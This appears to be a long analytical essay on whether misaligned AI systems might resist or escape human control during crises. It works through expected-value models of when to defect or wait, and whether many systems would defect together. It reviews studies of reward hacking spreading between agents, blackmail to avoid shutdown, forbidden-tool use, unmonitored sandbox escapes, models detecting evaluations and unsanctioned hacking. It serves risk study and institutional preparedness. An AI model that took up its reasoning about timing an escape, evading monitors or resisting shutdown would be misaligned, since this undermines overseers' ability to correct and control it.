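A single misaligned system that can weigh its prospects might value escaping human control at 100, a failed attempt at 0, and continued cooperation at 20. It would gain by trying to escape only if its chance of success were above 20 percent. If that chance is 5 percent in ordinary times, the system cooperates. If a crisis raises it to 30 percent, an attempt is worth 30, and the system does better by trying to escape.

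But the system may do better still by waiting. Suppose its odds would rise to 90 percent in a few years, when AI systems are more capable and people depend on them more, and that it has a 50 percent chance of not being replaced before then. Waiting then gives it a 45 percent chance overall (0.5 × 90), compared with 30 percent if it acts during the crisis, so a patient system would let the crisis pass.

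With these odds, waiting is better whenever the chance of surviving is above one in three. If developers replaced their models so often that the chance was only 20 percent, waiting would be worth 18 and the system would act during the crisis. Frequent replacement can therefore bring an attempt forward. This may still be good for people, because the early attempt succeeds 30 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the system that waits in the first example. A failed attempt would also alert people to the problem.

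However, the prospect of replacement does not deter a system from waiting if it expects its successor to share its aims. It then loses little by being replaced, and waiting could be worth up to 90.

The 30 percent also includes a guess about what other systems will do. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano argues that a lone defector is not generally a problem in a world full of AI systems, because the others would oppose it or report it to people. Defecting makes sense for each system only if it expects the others to join. As in a human revolt or coup, universal cooperation and universal defection are therefore both stable, because each system does what it expects the rest to do.

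Suppose the system's odds in the crisis are 60 percent if enough others join and 10 percent if they don't. If it puts the chance that they will join at 40 percent, its overall odds are 30 percent. If it puts that chance below 20 percent, its overall odds are also below 20 percent, and it should keep cooperating. A widely visible crisis could raise its estimate because each system can assume that the others have noticed the crisis too.

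Christiano mentions war as an outside shock that could tip AI systems into defecting, partly because it gives cover for strange behaviour. A few early defectors could then set off more. Carlsmith adds that a system might join an attempt in progress because it hopes to share the gains, or because people would tighten controls on every system after catching the first one. The easier it would be for AI systems to take over jointly, the fewer early defectors it takes to start this process.

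Christiano calls these conclusions speculative. He puts the probability of such outcomes in the tens of percent and thinks clear experimental evidence will probably appear first if the underlying problem is real.

### Comparisons with human conflict

The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) model a similar choice among people in *A Theory of Political Transitions*. In their model, a rich elite rules and the poor can threaten revolution. A revolution destroys part of that year's income but brings the poor a lasting gain. To use invented figures, suppose it costs the poor half their income for that year and the gain is worth 40. Revolution is not worthwhile in a normal year, when they earn 100 and would lose 50, but it is in a recession, when they earn 70 and would lose 35.

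The elite can try to prevent this by sharing some of its wealth. But the threat is temporary, so the poor have reason to doubt that the sharing will outlast the recession. The elite may therefore have to give them the vote, which is harder to take back. By the same logic, AI systems with temporary power in a crisis would value lasting changes, such as permanent permissions, more than favours that people could later withdraw.

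The comparison is weakest on whether separate systems would act together. Acemoglu and Robinson treat all poor people as identical and assume that each gains personally from taking part, so nobody has a reason to stay at home while others take the risks. In their model, a revolution always succeeds if enough people join, and a recession changes only how much they lose by revolting. A crisis might also make cooperation less rewarding for AI systems, so that they lose less by defecting, but in the worked example above it matters because it improves their odds of success.

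Military coups may be a closer comparison because the officers who carry them out already hold positions inside the state. Acemoglu and Robinson note that many coups also happen in hard times, including those in Brazil in 1964, Chile in 1973 and Argentina in 1976. But officers can sound each other out in private for months, so they may act together because they coordinated rather than because each responded separately to the same event.

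Some evidence suggests that temporary shocks open such windows. *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (Brückner and Ciccone, 2011) studied sub-Saharan African countries from 1980 to 2004, using changes in rainfall to isolate economic shocks that politics had not caused. A temporary 1 percent fall in income raised the probability of a transition to democracy by 1.3 percentage points, compared with an average probability of 3.6 percent a year. In countries where farming was a smaller part of the economy, rainfall had no significant effect on income or democracy, which suggests that droughts mattered mainly because they made people poorer.

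The sample contains only about 25 transitions, and Brückner and Ciccone acknowledge that rainfall might also affect politics directly. For example, drought leads rural families to send young men to the cities, where it may be easier to organise. They also measured an outcome very different from a takeover, since citizens pressed their rulers for concessions and got them. A misaligned system that made its demands openly would risk being shut down or retrained.

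In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers AI systems with roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with ours, and the ability to reason strategically. He uses the bargaining model of war, in which two sides dispute a pot of resources and fighting destroys part of it. If each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and war would destroy 20 percent of the pot, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot to each. Any peaceful division that gives each side more than 0.4 of the pot is better for both.

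War can still happen if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the AI side puts its chance of winning at 70 percent, and people put theirs at 60 percent. To settle without fighting, the AI side would want at least 56 percent of the total and people would want at least 48 percent, which adds up to more than the whole. Goldstein expects such disagreement to be common because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there is no earlier conflict of this kind to learn from. A crisis would probably make the disagreement worse, since neither side would know how much of the other's capacity was still working.

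War can also happen when neither side can trust the other to keep a deal. Goldstein worries that AI systems will keep growing stronger and could later demand better terms, which gives people a reason to strike early. AI systems' power would also fall as people recovered from a crisis, so the systems could not rely on people to honour concessions made during it. Even a bargain about an off switch is hard to reach, because accepting the switch would make the AI systems weaker.

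The bargaining model assumes that two sides know about each other and can make offers, but a hidden misaligned system would expose itself by opening negotiations. Goldstein argues that AI systems would not need a government of their own to fight, since they could fight with little coordination, like guerrillas in a civil war, and that a weak state would be especially vulnerable. But his analysis of the causes of war mostly treats the AI systems as one side, so we can't use it to judge how likely separate systems are to join together. He suggests building AI systems with very different designs to make joint action harder.

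### How AI agents behave in experiments

Misconduct spread quickly between AI agents, without any agreement among them, in a set of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). The misconduct was reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to bypass the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

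Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected reduced cheating but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

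Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated, and no submission carried a label. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

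Another result may be more relevant to a crisis, because honest work can stop succeeding in one. Some agents saw that six honest teammates had written code that failed the faulty test. Of these agents, 14 percent cheated even though they had not been shown an example of cheating, compared with almost none of the agents that saw an empty file.

The experiments show that many agents may change their behaviour at the same time in response to something they can all see, but they do not show agents attempting a takeover. The agents were trying to pass a test that people had set, and they had no apparent plan to escape control. One OpenAI model accounted for about 80 percent of the agents, and all the tasks were programming problems. The effect in the networks did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

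Simulated wars provide evidence about how AI systems act under pressure. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

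GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. The median of its highest moves also rose with a deadline, from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. This fits the reasoning about waiting, because on the last turn there is no later opportunity to wait for. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two.

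Some details make the results less alarming. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war, but both times it had chosen a lower level of escalation, which the simulation's random accidents raised to the maximum. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Some prompts also said that the opportunity might not come again, which encourages a player to act at once. Most importantly, the models were playing national leaders, as Payne had asked, so their attacks on fictional rivals are not evidence that a model would turn against its own operators.

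How researchers present the decision also affects whether models take part. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models took part when the same decision was a move in a board game designed so that launching was always the best move.

A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less use of nuclear options. It asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The models chose nuclear threats or use in 8 to 23 percent of their answers on escalation, and most of these were threats. The rate rose for three of the eight models when added sentences described a threat to the state's survival and raised a nuclear strike as an option.

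Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Copies of one model may therefore respond differently to the same crisis. This makes a uniform revolt less likely, but many copies could still defect. If one in ten did, a thousand copies would include a hundred defectors, and the other nine hundred might report them.

Other tests put an AI system under pressure while it does its own job. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave 16 models access to the email of a fictional company. In the best-known version, the model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. Later that year, Scale AI and university researchers published PropensityBench,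 which measures how often agents use a forbidden tool when the permitted one doesn't work. On average, the models used the forbidden tool in about 19 percent of scenarios without added pressure and 47 percent with pressure such as deadlines or financial losses.

Among these results, blackmail to prevent a shutdown comes closest to resisting human control. But it involved one system in a fictional office, and the researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to protect itself or its goal. The models did not try to recruit other systems or gain power over anything beyond that situation. Companies have since replaced the models in both tests. Whether such tests would reveal a system hiding its aims is a separate question.

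### Reasons to expect different systems to behave differently

One objection is that misaligned systems would want different things. Suppose five equally strong systems with incompatible aims took over together and divided control equally. Success would be worth 20 to each, no more than cooperation, so none would have reason to take the risk. Two such systems would get 50 each and need a chance of success above 40 percent, which the crisis in the earlier example does not provide.

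This objection is strong against a planned alliance but weaker against a correlated failure. Carlsmith points out that people could lose control even while power-seeking systems were fighting each other. Some aims are also compatible. One system might aim to control how its own work is scored and another to keep its computers running, and neither would have to give anything up for the other.

Many systems might also side with people. The ratio R, AI power divided by response capacity, counts all AI systems as potential opponents. Suppose R would be 2 in a crisis if every system defected. If systems holding half of the AI power defected and the rest stayed neutral, R would be 1. If the rest helped people instead, R would be 0.5. If every system that didn't defect helped people, systems holding three quarters of the AI power would have to defect for R to reach 1.

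Vaid's results give this some support. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But warnings were much less effective once the automatic check had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 82 percent of agents still copied a cheat labeled as accepted, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label.

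Loyal AI systems are less reassuring if they share a fault with the systems that defect. Rival companies train their models on similar text with similar methods, so the models may have similar hidden aims. Carlsmith also sees a problem with relying on AI systems to restrain each other, because the systems used as guards would be part of any group able to take over. In a crisis, people may not be able to tell which systems are still loyal.

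A third objection is that many AI systems are not agents with long-term plans. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that someone from fifty years ago might have found an AI assistant in every phone alarming, yet nobody worries that Siri will conspire to give everyone wrong directions. The commenter thinks we can learn how future agents will behave only by carefully studying real models. Even an agent that works through long tasks has no reason to wait for a better opportunity if it stops when the task is done and remembers nothing. The calculation about waiting applies only to systems whose aims last from one task to the next.

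### Failing together without intent

AI systems can fail at the same time without planning to. Suppose ten essential services each use an AI system that has a 10 percent chance of failing in the unfamiliar conditions of a crisis. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least five services fail is about 0.2 percent. If all ten use the same model and share a weakness, the chance that they all fail is 10 percent. Each service looks equally safe in both cases when tested alone, so only someone who knows that they share a model can see the danger.

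Something similar happened on a small scale early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Shoppers changed their habits within days, and *MIT Technology Review* reported in May 2020 that this had disrupted machine-learning systems that managed stock, detected fraud and planned marketing. The systems had been trained on normal behaviour, and none of them had any aim of its own. Staff were able to correct them by hand because enough people still understood the work.

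Systems can also make each other's failures worse. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes after a large automated sale interacted with other trading programs reacting to the same falling prices. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped to stop the fall, and prices mostly recovered within the hour. Such a short pause does almost no harm in a market, but hospitals and power grids cannot always pause safely.

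Failures like these leave no working system that could resist correction. But some systems that still work may resist correction simply to finish their tasks. Peiris (2026), in *AI Can Chart a Course to Disaster Faster Than Humans Can Notice*, describes an Anthropic model that tried 25 ways around a block after a safety check went offline, apparently only to complete its task. If an outage disabled such checks in many organisations at once, many agents might start working around their controls in the same week, even without a goal of gaining power.

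Accidental failures could also hide deliberate ones. Suppose 20 systems fail in a crisis, 18 of them by accident and two because they have defected, and investigators can examine five a week. If they cannot tell the two kinds apart beforehand, they will find the second defector on the fourteenth inspection on average, near the end of the third week. In ordinary times, with only the two defectors to examine, they would find both in the first week. A crisis could therefore give a few defectors the time they need even if nearly every other system was harmless.

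## What good behaviour in ordinary times shows about behaviour in a crisis

A company whose AI agents have worked for two years without resisting control will want to count that record in their favour. The record comes from ordinary times, when the company's ability to respond to resistance was intact. It could support the conclusion that the agents do not want to resist, or that people would stop them and repair the damage if they resisted.

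Two years of good results don't show whether an AI agent has no wish to resist or the security team has been keeping it in check. If half of the team falls ill in a crisis, an agent with no wish to resist is still safe, but a company that has been relying on the team loses its protection as the team shrinks.

### Why a clean record is weak evidence of motives

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an agent cooperates only while resistance would fail, and a 90 percent chance that it would cooperate regardless. While response capacity is intact, both kinds of agent behave well every day. A thousand days of good behaviour leave the assessor's estimate at 10 percent, because both kinds were certain to produce that record.

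A clean record is evidence against opportunism only if an opportunistic agent would sometimes make mistakes. If such an agent has a one in a thousand chance of revealing itself each day, it has a 37 percent chance of getting through a thousand days undetected. A clean record over that period would lower the estimated probability that the agent is opportunistic from 10 percent to about 4 percent. If the daily chance is one in ten thousand, the estimate falls only to 9 percent. An agent that is better at judging when people are watching will slip less often, so the same record is weaker evidence when the agent is more capable.

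A company that runs a thousand copies of an agent collects a thousand agent-days of evidence every day, so in two months even the more careful kind would slip about six times. But somebody has to recognise those slips, which can be hard because agents also make plenty of honest mistakes, and a clumsy attempt to copy a password can look much like a bug.

Evidence about recovery is easier to collect, since a company can measure how long its staff take to withdraw an AI agent's access, and that time depends mostly on the staff and their tools. But it goes out of date faster, because a time measured with a full team is almost no guide to how long three people working from home would take.

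### The early failures that a shock would skip

The hopeful view of gradual progress depends less on good behaviour than on early, minor failures that developers can learn from.

Suppose there are 100 misaligned systems, and each will defect once its chance of success reaches a certain threshold. The thresholds are spread evenly from 1 to 100 percent. If the chance rises by one percentage point a month, one system defects each month, the first ones nearly always fail, and people have a month to study each case before the next. If a crisis instead raises the chance from 5 to 40 percent in a week, the 35 systems with thresholds in that range all defect that week. The people facing them have seen only five failures, all by the systems with the lowest thresholds.

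Copies of one model may all have the same threshold, in which case even a gradual rise produces no early failures. A commenter on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, an essay by OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, works through this case. In the example, the AI's chance of success rises by one point a day, and the AI acts once it estimates that chance at 23 percent. Nothing looks wrong up to day 22. A cautious company might trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it acts on day 18, when its real chance is 18 percent. With reasonable luck, the company could then contain it and study what happened. If the threshold were 99 percent, the same trick would provoke an attempt with a 94 percent chance of success.

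The commenter is not optimistic about the plan, since nobody knows the threshold or how to measure an AI's estimate of its own chances. A crisis makes the plan even harder to carry out. If the AI's chance of success rises by 35 points within a week, it will exceed a five-point margin before the company tests again.

### The dispute over an untested gap

Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as the central problem of alignment even without a crisis. In their book, which Barak quotes, they call the greatest difficulty "navigating the gap between before and after". People can learn from failures while AI systems are still unable to take over, but a failure after that point would leave nobody to learn from it. They compare the crossing to a rocket launch, because engineers can run simulations and test the parts on the ground but can adjust very little after liftoff. In their view, even if AI capability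 grows smoothly, alignment methods will at some point have to work in conditions where nobody has tried them.

Barak thinks this picture is too binary. He expects a long sequence of models, each a little more capable than the last, with companies giving each one slightly longer and more independent work. In one comparison from the discussion, people test a colleague, Bob, as the mock dictator of a town before making him the real dictator of a country. Barak answers that there will be many generations of Bobs, doing an intern's work, then a senior employee's, then managing teams of other Bobs, and perhaps running a real town before a province. For all of them to seem perfectly helpful until the end, they would have to hide their intentions without a single slip while still failing at other tasks. He thinks people would be far more likely to see increasingly large failures. He accepts that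 people might explain these failures away, so that humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all".

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a forum post that also replies to the book, divides the gap into small steps. Developers first build agents that follow instructions on research tasks that would take a person a year, when developers can still check the work. They then ask those agents to build a successor that people can trust with two-year tasks, and so on. The post argues that no step involves an extreme change of conditions, because the work of oversight grows along with the systems' abilities. It also cites research in which models trained to follow instructions in one narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also followed them in programming and in other languages. One commenter objects that Claude still cheats on one-hour programming tasks.

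None of these writers discusses an outside crisis, and such a crisis would affect their arguments in different ways. In the book's story, the systems that could resist are much more intelligent than the ones people tested. In a sudden crisis, the systems have the same training and habits as the week before, and only their opportunities have changed. An assessor can therefore rely on past tests of a model's skills, and on tests of its character to the extent that good behaviour did not depend on the likelihood of getting caught. The gap between the tests and the crisis is smaller than the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but resistance has still become a serious option for the first time, which is what they worry about most.

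A crisis weakens Barak's argument more. He argues that continuity protects people partly because a society of humans using AI grows stronger at the same pace as the AI does. A pandemic that closes offices breaks that link within weeks. He also grants that once AI models are deeply embedded in the world's infrastructure, they could do almost unlimited damage "if all of these models were to suddenly and simultaneously act maliciously". He doubts they would do so without a long run of smaller failures first, but a crisis is one of the few things that could lead them all to act at once.

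Barak also objects to the idea that a model could lie in wait. It would have to develop covert aims, care about nothing short of taking over, identify with later models, and stay quiet until one of them was strong enough. A model waiting for a crisis would not have to identify with later models, but a crisis would have to occur while it was in service. At the rate of one crisis every five years assumed in the earlier timing example, a model in service for a year would meet one about 18 percent of the time. The outside crisis therefore replaces one of Barak's unlikely conditions with a moderately unlikely one.

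The forum post's argument depends on whether the crisis changes the agents' work. An agent that schedules nurses in a pandemic is still scheduling nurses, and its habit of following instructions may well carry over. If the hospital also puts it in charge of buying drugs and choosing which wards to close, the case is closer to one the post sets aside in a footnote. The post concedes there that nobody could be very confident about AI systems suddenly put in charge of an autonomous military and told to do what they think best.

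Another commenter in the Barak discussion describes a situation in which misaligned systems would be hard to study. Let X be the level of capability at which they can reliably hide their aims, and Y the level at which they could take over. If Y is far above X, people can only study systems below X, but their methods have to work on systems all the way up to Y. A crisis temporarily lowers Y. Suppose X is 50 on some scale and a crisis lowers Y from 80 to 60. Systems between 60 and 80 that have been hiding their aims could then take over. If Y falls to 45, systems between 45 and 50 could too, but they can't reliably hide their aims, so people have probably caught some of them already. Lessons from earlier failures therefore apply best to the weakest systems that a crisis could make dangerous.

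### Several protections that fail together

Developers combine several methods of making AI systems safe, hoping that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, work out how much this helps. If ten methods each had a 10 percent chance of failing and were independent, they would all fail one time in ten billion. If they had the same weakness, like the ten services that shared a model, they would all fail 10 percent of the time.

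Dung and Mai compare seven methods of training and design against seven conditions in which such methods may fail, and tentatively conclude that the methods share many weaknesses. One shared condition is that developers become unwilling to accept the loss of performance that safety may require. Another is a sudden jump in capability. An outside crisis could easily make developers in every organisation unwilling to accept that loss at once, though it does not cause jumps in capability. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring, the protection a crisis is most likely to weaken.

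They also cite a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The researchers trained a model to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared in its instructions, then applied the standard safety methods, but the model still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. The experiment shows that these methods can leave a hidden condition in place, though not that ordinary training creates one. If a real model had such a condition, and news of a government collapse happened to satisfy it, no amount of testing in normal times would be likely to reveal it.

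### Small crises as trials

The best defence of evidence from ordinary times is that ordinary times include small crises. Outages, strikes, floods and flu seasons all reduce response capacity somewhere, and AI systems keep working through them. If agents behave well in a series of these crises, each a little worse than the last, people can observe the intermediate stages that a single large shock would skip. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* makes a similar point about engineering in general. People sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in less dangerous but similar enough situations.

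How well past behaviour predicts behaviour in the next crisis depends on how often the next crisis is much larger than any before it. Suppose the sizes of crises are independent and drawn from the same distribution. After n crises, the next one is as likely as any earlier one to be the largest, so it sets a record with probability 1/(n + 1). After nine crises, that probability is 10 percent, and the probability that at least one of the next nine sets a record is 50 percent.

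The distribution also determines by how much a new record is likely to beat the old one. If the multipliers have a Pareto tail with index α, the chance of a multiplier above m is proportional to m^(−α). If the old record is M, the chance that a new record is more than k times as large is (kM)^(−α)/M^(−α) = k^(−α), whatever M is. A new record is more than ten times the old one 32 percent of the time if α is 0.5, 10 percent if α is 1, and 1 percent if α is 2. With a heavy tail, people may therefore go through many small crises and then meet one that is ten times worse.

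Researchers have estimated tails for several kinds of disaster. In a 2018 study of wars between states from 1823 to 2003, Aaron Clauset found an exponent of 1.53 for the density of battle deaths, which corresponds to an α of 0.53. In 2010, Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette estimated an α of about 0.7 for the number of personal records exposed in a data breach. The table also includes Marani and colleagues' figure for epidemics and Barro and Jin's for economic disasters. Its last two columns are calculated from the formula.

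| Kind of disaster | Measure of size | α | New record more than twice the old | More than ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wars between states (Clauset) | Battle deaths | 0.53 | 69% | 30% |
| Data breaches (Maillart and Sornette) | Personal records exposed | 0.7 | 62% | 20% |
| Epidemics (Marani and colleagues) | Deaths per head of population per year | 0.71 | 61% | 19% |
| Economic disasters (Barro and Jin) | Normal consumption divided by disaster consumption | about 4 | 6% | 0.01% |

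These estimates are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. For instance, Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest concluded in 2016 that the sizes of data breaches fit a log-normal distribution, whose tail is eventually thinner than any Pareto tail.

A worse difficulty is that deaths, records and dollars don't measure response capacity. Even an unprecedented death toll may barely move the multiplier, as the earlier figures for the 1918 influenza suggest. An economic disaster can move the multiplier much more than it moves consumption. If the remaining share of response capacity is the fourth power of the remaining share of consumption, as in the earlier example, an α of 4 for consumption becomes an α of 1 for the multiplier. The chance that a new record is at least ten times the old one is then 10 percent instead of 0.01 percent. No one has measured the tail of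 the multiplier itself.

The 1/(n + 1) rule also assumes that nothing else is changing, but AI power is changing. The important quantity is the highest R that systems have experienced, and R rises between crises as well as during them. If R doubles from one crisis to the next, α is 1 and no crisis lowers R, the tenth crisis takes R to a new high about 60 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent under the rule.

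The number of useful trials is also small. AI agents have been in wide use for only a few years, and different kinds of crisis test different things. If nine past crises were three pandemics, three wars and three outages, the next one has a 25 percent chance of being the worst of its kind. A trial is also useful only if someone observed how the systems behaved. Companies investigated their networks during the outages of November 2026, but no published account compares how AI agents behaved before and during the disruption. Even with such observations, good behaviour in a crisis that raised R to 0.3 would be evidence only about systems willing to act at 0.3, not about those that would wait for a higher value.

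### What outside reviewers have concluded

AI companies have made the most detailed public arguments that their current systems are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had by 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5, and argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment is unlikely. A central claim is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. If that is right, the absence of serious misbehaviour in Anthropic's records is real evidence, because a model that tried something would probably have left traces.

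METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They describe the review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

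Some limits on what a model can do come from the model itself, and a crisis would not remove them. A model that loses track of a secret plan after a few hours will do so in a pandemic as well. Other limits depend on the people trying to stop it, so an assessor has to consider how a crisis would affect those people. Suppose a model could copy itself to outside computers and run there for six days before someone found it, but needed 20 days to make its position permanent. In ordinary times, an assessor would be right to judge it too weak to succeed. If a crisis kept three quarters of the responders from working and the search took four times as long, the model would have 24 days. That judgement would then be wrong, even though the model's own abilities had not changed.

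Anthropic's argument that it would limit the damage depends on similar conditions. For reversible harm, the argument is that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, many of its attempts would take place where Anthropic monitors, and Anthropic would detect at least one and act on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes five independent attempts, each with an 80 percent chance of being on a monitored system, and that monitors flag half of the attempts on those systems. Anthropic then has a 92 percent chance of catching at least one. Much of the monitoring is automatic, so it might continue through a crisis. But if overworked staff follow up only one flag in five, the chance that they act on any attempt drops to 34 percent.

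The report also concentrates on models that Anthropic uses internally, and judges catastrophic harm from outside customers' use to be less likely. This focus is sensible for a developer, but it largely leaves out the many agents that could be spread through hospitals, banks and ministries, organisations that rarely have anything like Anthropic's monitoring.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on limited capabilities when it agreed that the risk from the much weaker Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. This argument gets weaker with each generation of models. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which deals with AI speeding up AI research, the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

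Outsiders can check only some of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. Four weeks is enough to learn how a company normally supervises its agents, but nobody has yet publicly asked the companies whether they could still do so with a third of their staff.

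### Systems that expect a test

Good behaviour in ordinary times is also weaker evidence if AI systems can tell when people are testing them. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported that in 96 percent of the episodes of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

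A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and a careful model might raise the question and then behave as it would anywhere else. The figure also comes from a single test. Still, it is hard to treat good behaviour in that test as evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

Watching models at work may not fill the gap for long. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. For example, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed problems of about six minutes. When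 an agent needs to write less, there is less for a monitor to check in its written reasoning.

AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. But the model refused to try in 64 percent of episodes, so at most about 16 percent of episodes ended in a silent escape, and AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor also caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

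An AI system's suspicion that it is being tested could protect people in a real crisis. A system like the one in the earlier act-or-wait example, with a 30 percent chance of success and 20 units to lose, would gain by acting if it were sure the crisis was real. If it instead assigns probability t to people having staged the crisis, in which case an attempt is bound to fail, acting is worth only 30 × (1 − t) units. That is more than the 20 units it would lose only if t is below one third, so otherwise it should keep cooperating.

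But that protection probably fades as a crisis goes on. Researchers can fake an email about an outage in minutes, but not easily three months of consistent news, prices and messages from thousands of strangers. A system that reasons well about its situation should therefore become more confident that a large crisis is real than it was during a drill. Drills cannot reproduce that confidence, and the system would be most dangerous when it has it.

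### When models mistook real systems for simulated ones

Recent models have not always reasoned that well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during tests of their hacking skills. A mistake in the set-up had connected the models to the open internet, although their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models came across evidence that the systems were real, discounted it and carried on. Anthropic judged the models to have been reckless, and found no attempt to conceal what they did.

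Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Neither fault in the models requires a hidden plan, and the false instructions were partly to blame. A separate case is harder to blame on false instructions, because AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In both cases the models ran without the cyber safeguards that come with Anthropic's general releases.

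A real emergency may look familiar to an agent that has met hundreds of artificial ones in training and testing. In both, the manager can be unreachable, the usual checks offline, a deadline close and the agent's permissions unusual. An agent that mistakes the real emergency for an exercise might disconnect a hospital's records to finish its task, believing that no patients exist. That would be a breakdown rather than defection, but it would still occupy responders when they are most needed.

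The incidents also bear on recovery. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. That search missed a group of transcripts, and the company did not find the fourth case, which dated from January, until August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious. This suggests such incidents are rare in tests, although most of those transcripts probably came from runs with no internet access. But even with its full staff and all its records, the company took about seven months to discover that one of its models had broken into someone else's computers, and many crises are over sooner than that.

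## Testing and preparing institutions before a crisis

Before a crisis, an organisation can learn much of what it would need to know about its AI systems during one. This takes five steps: listing the functions that depend on AI, working out the smallest shock that would leave it unable to control those systems, rehearsing for a crisis, limiting emergency permissions, and deciding who may order a shutdown.

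In an invented example, AI systems run 12 of an electricity grid operator's critical functions, such as forecasting demand and scheduling repairs. Running each function by hand takes nine people, counting all shifts, and the operator has 120 staff trained to do this.

### Listing what depends on AI

For each function, the list should show which AI systems it uses, who supplies the underlying model, and who could do the work without that model. Stix and colleagues would also mark "high-stakes" uses, in which a malfunction would do severe harm and leave little time to respond. They recommend tracing how a failure could spread to connected systems, including ordinary software.

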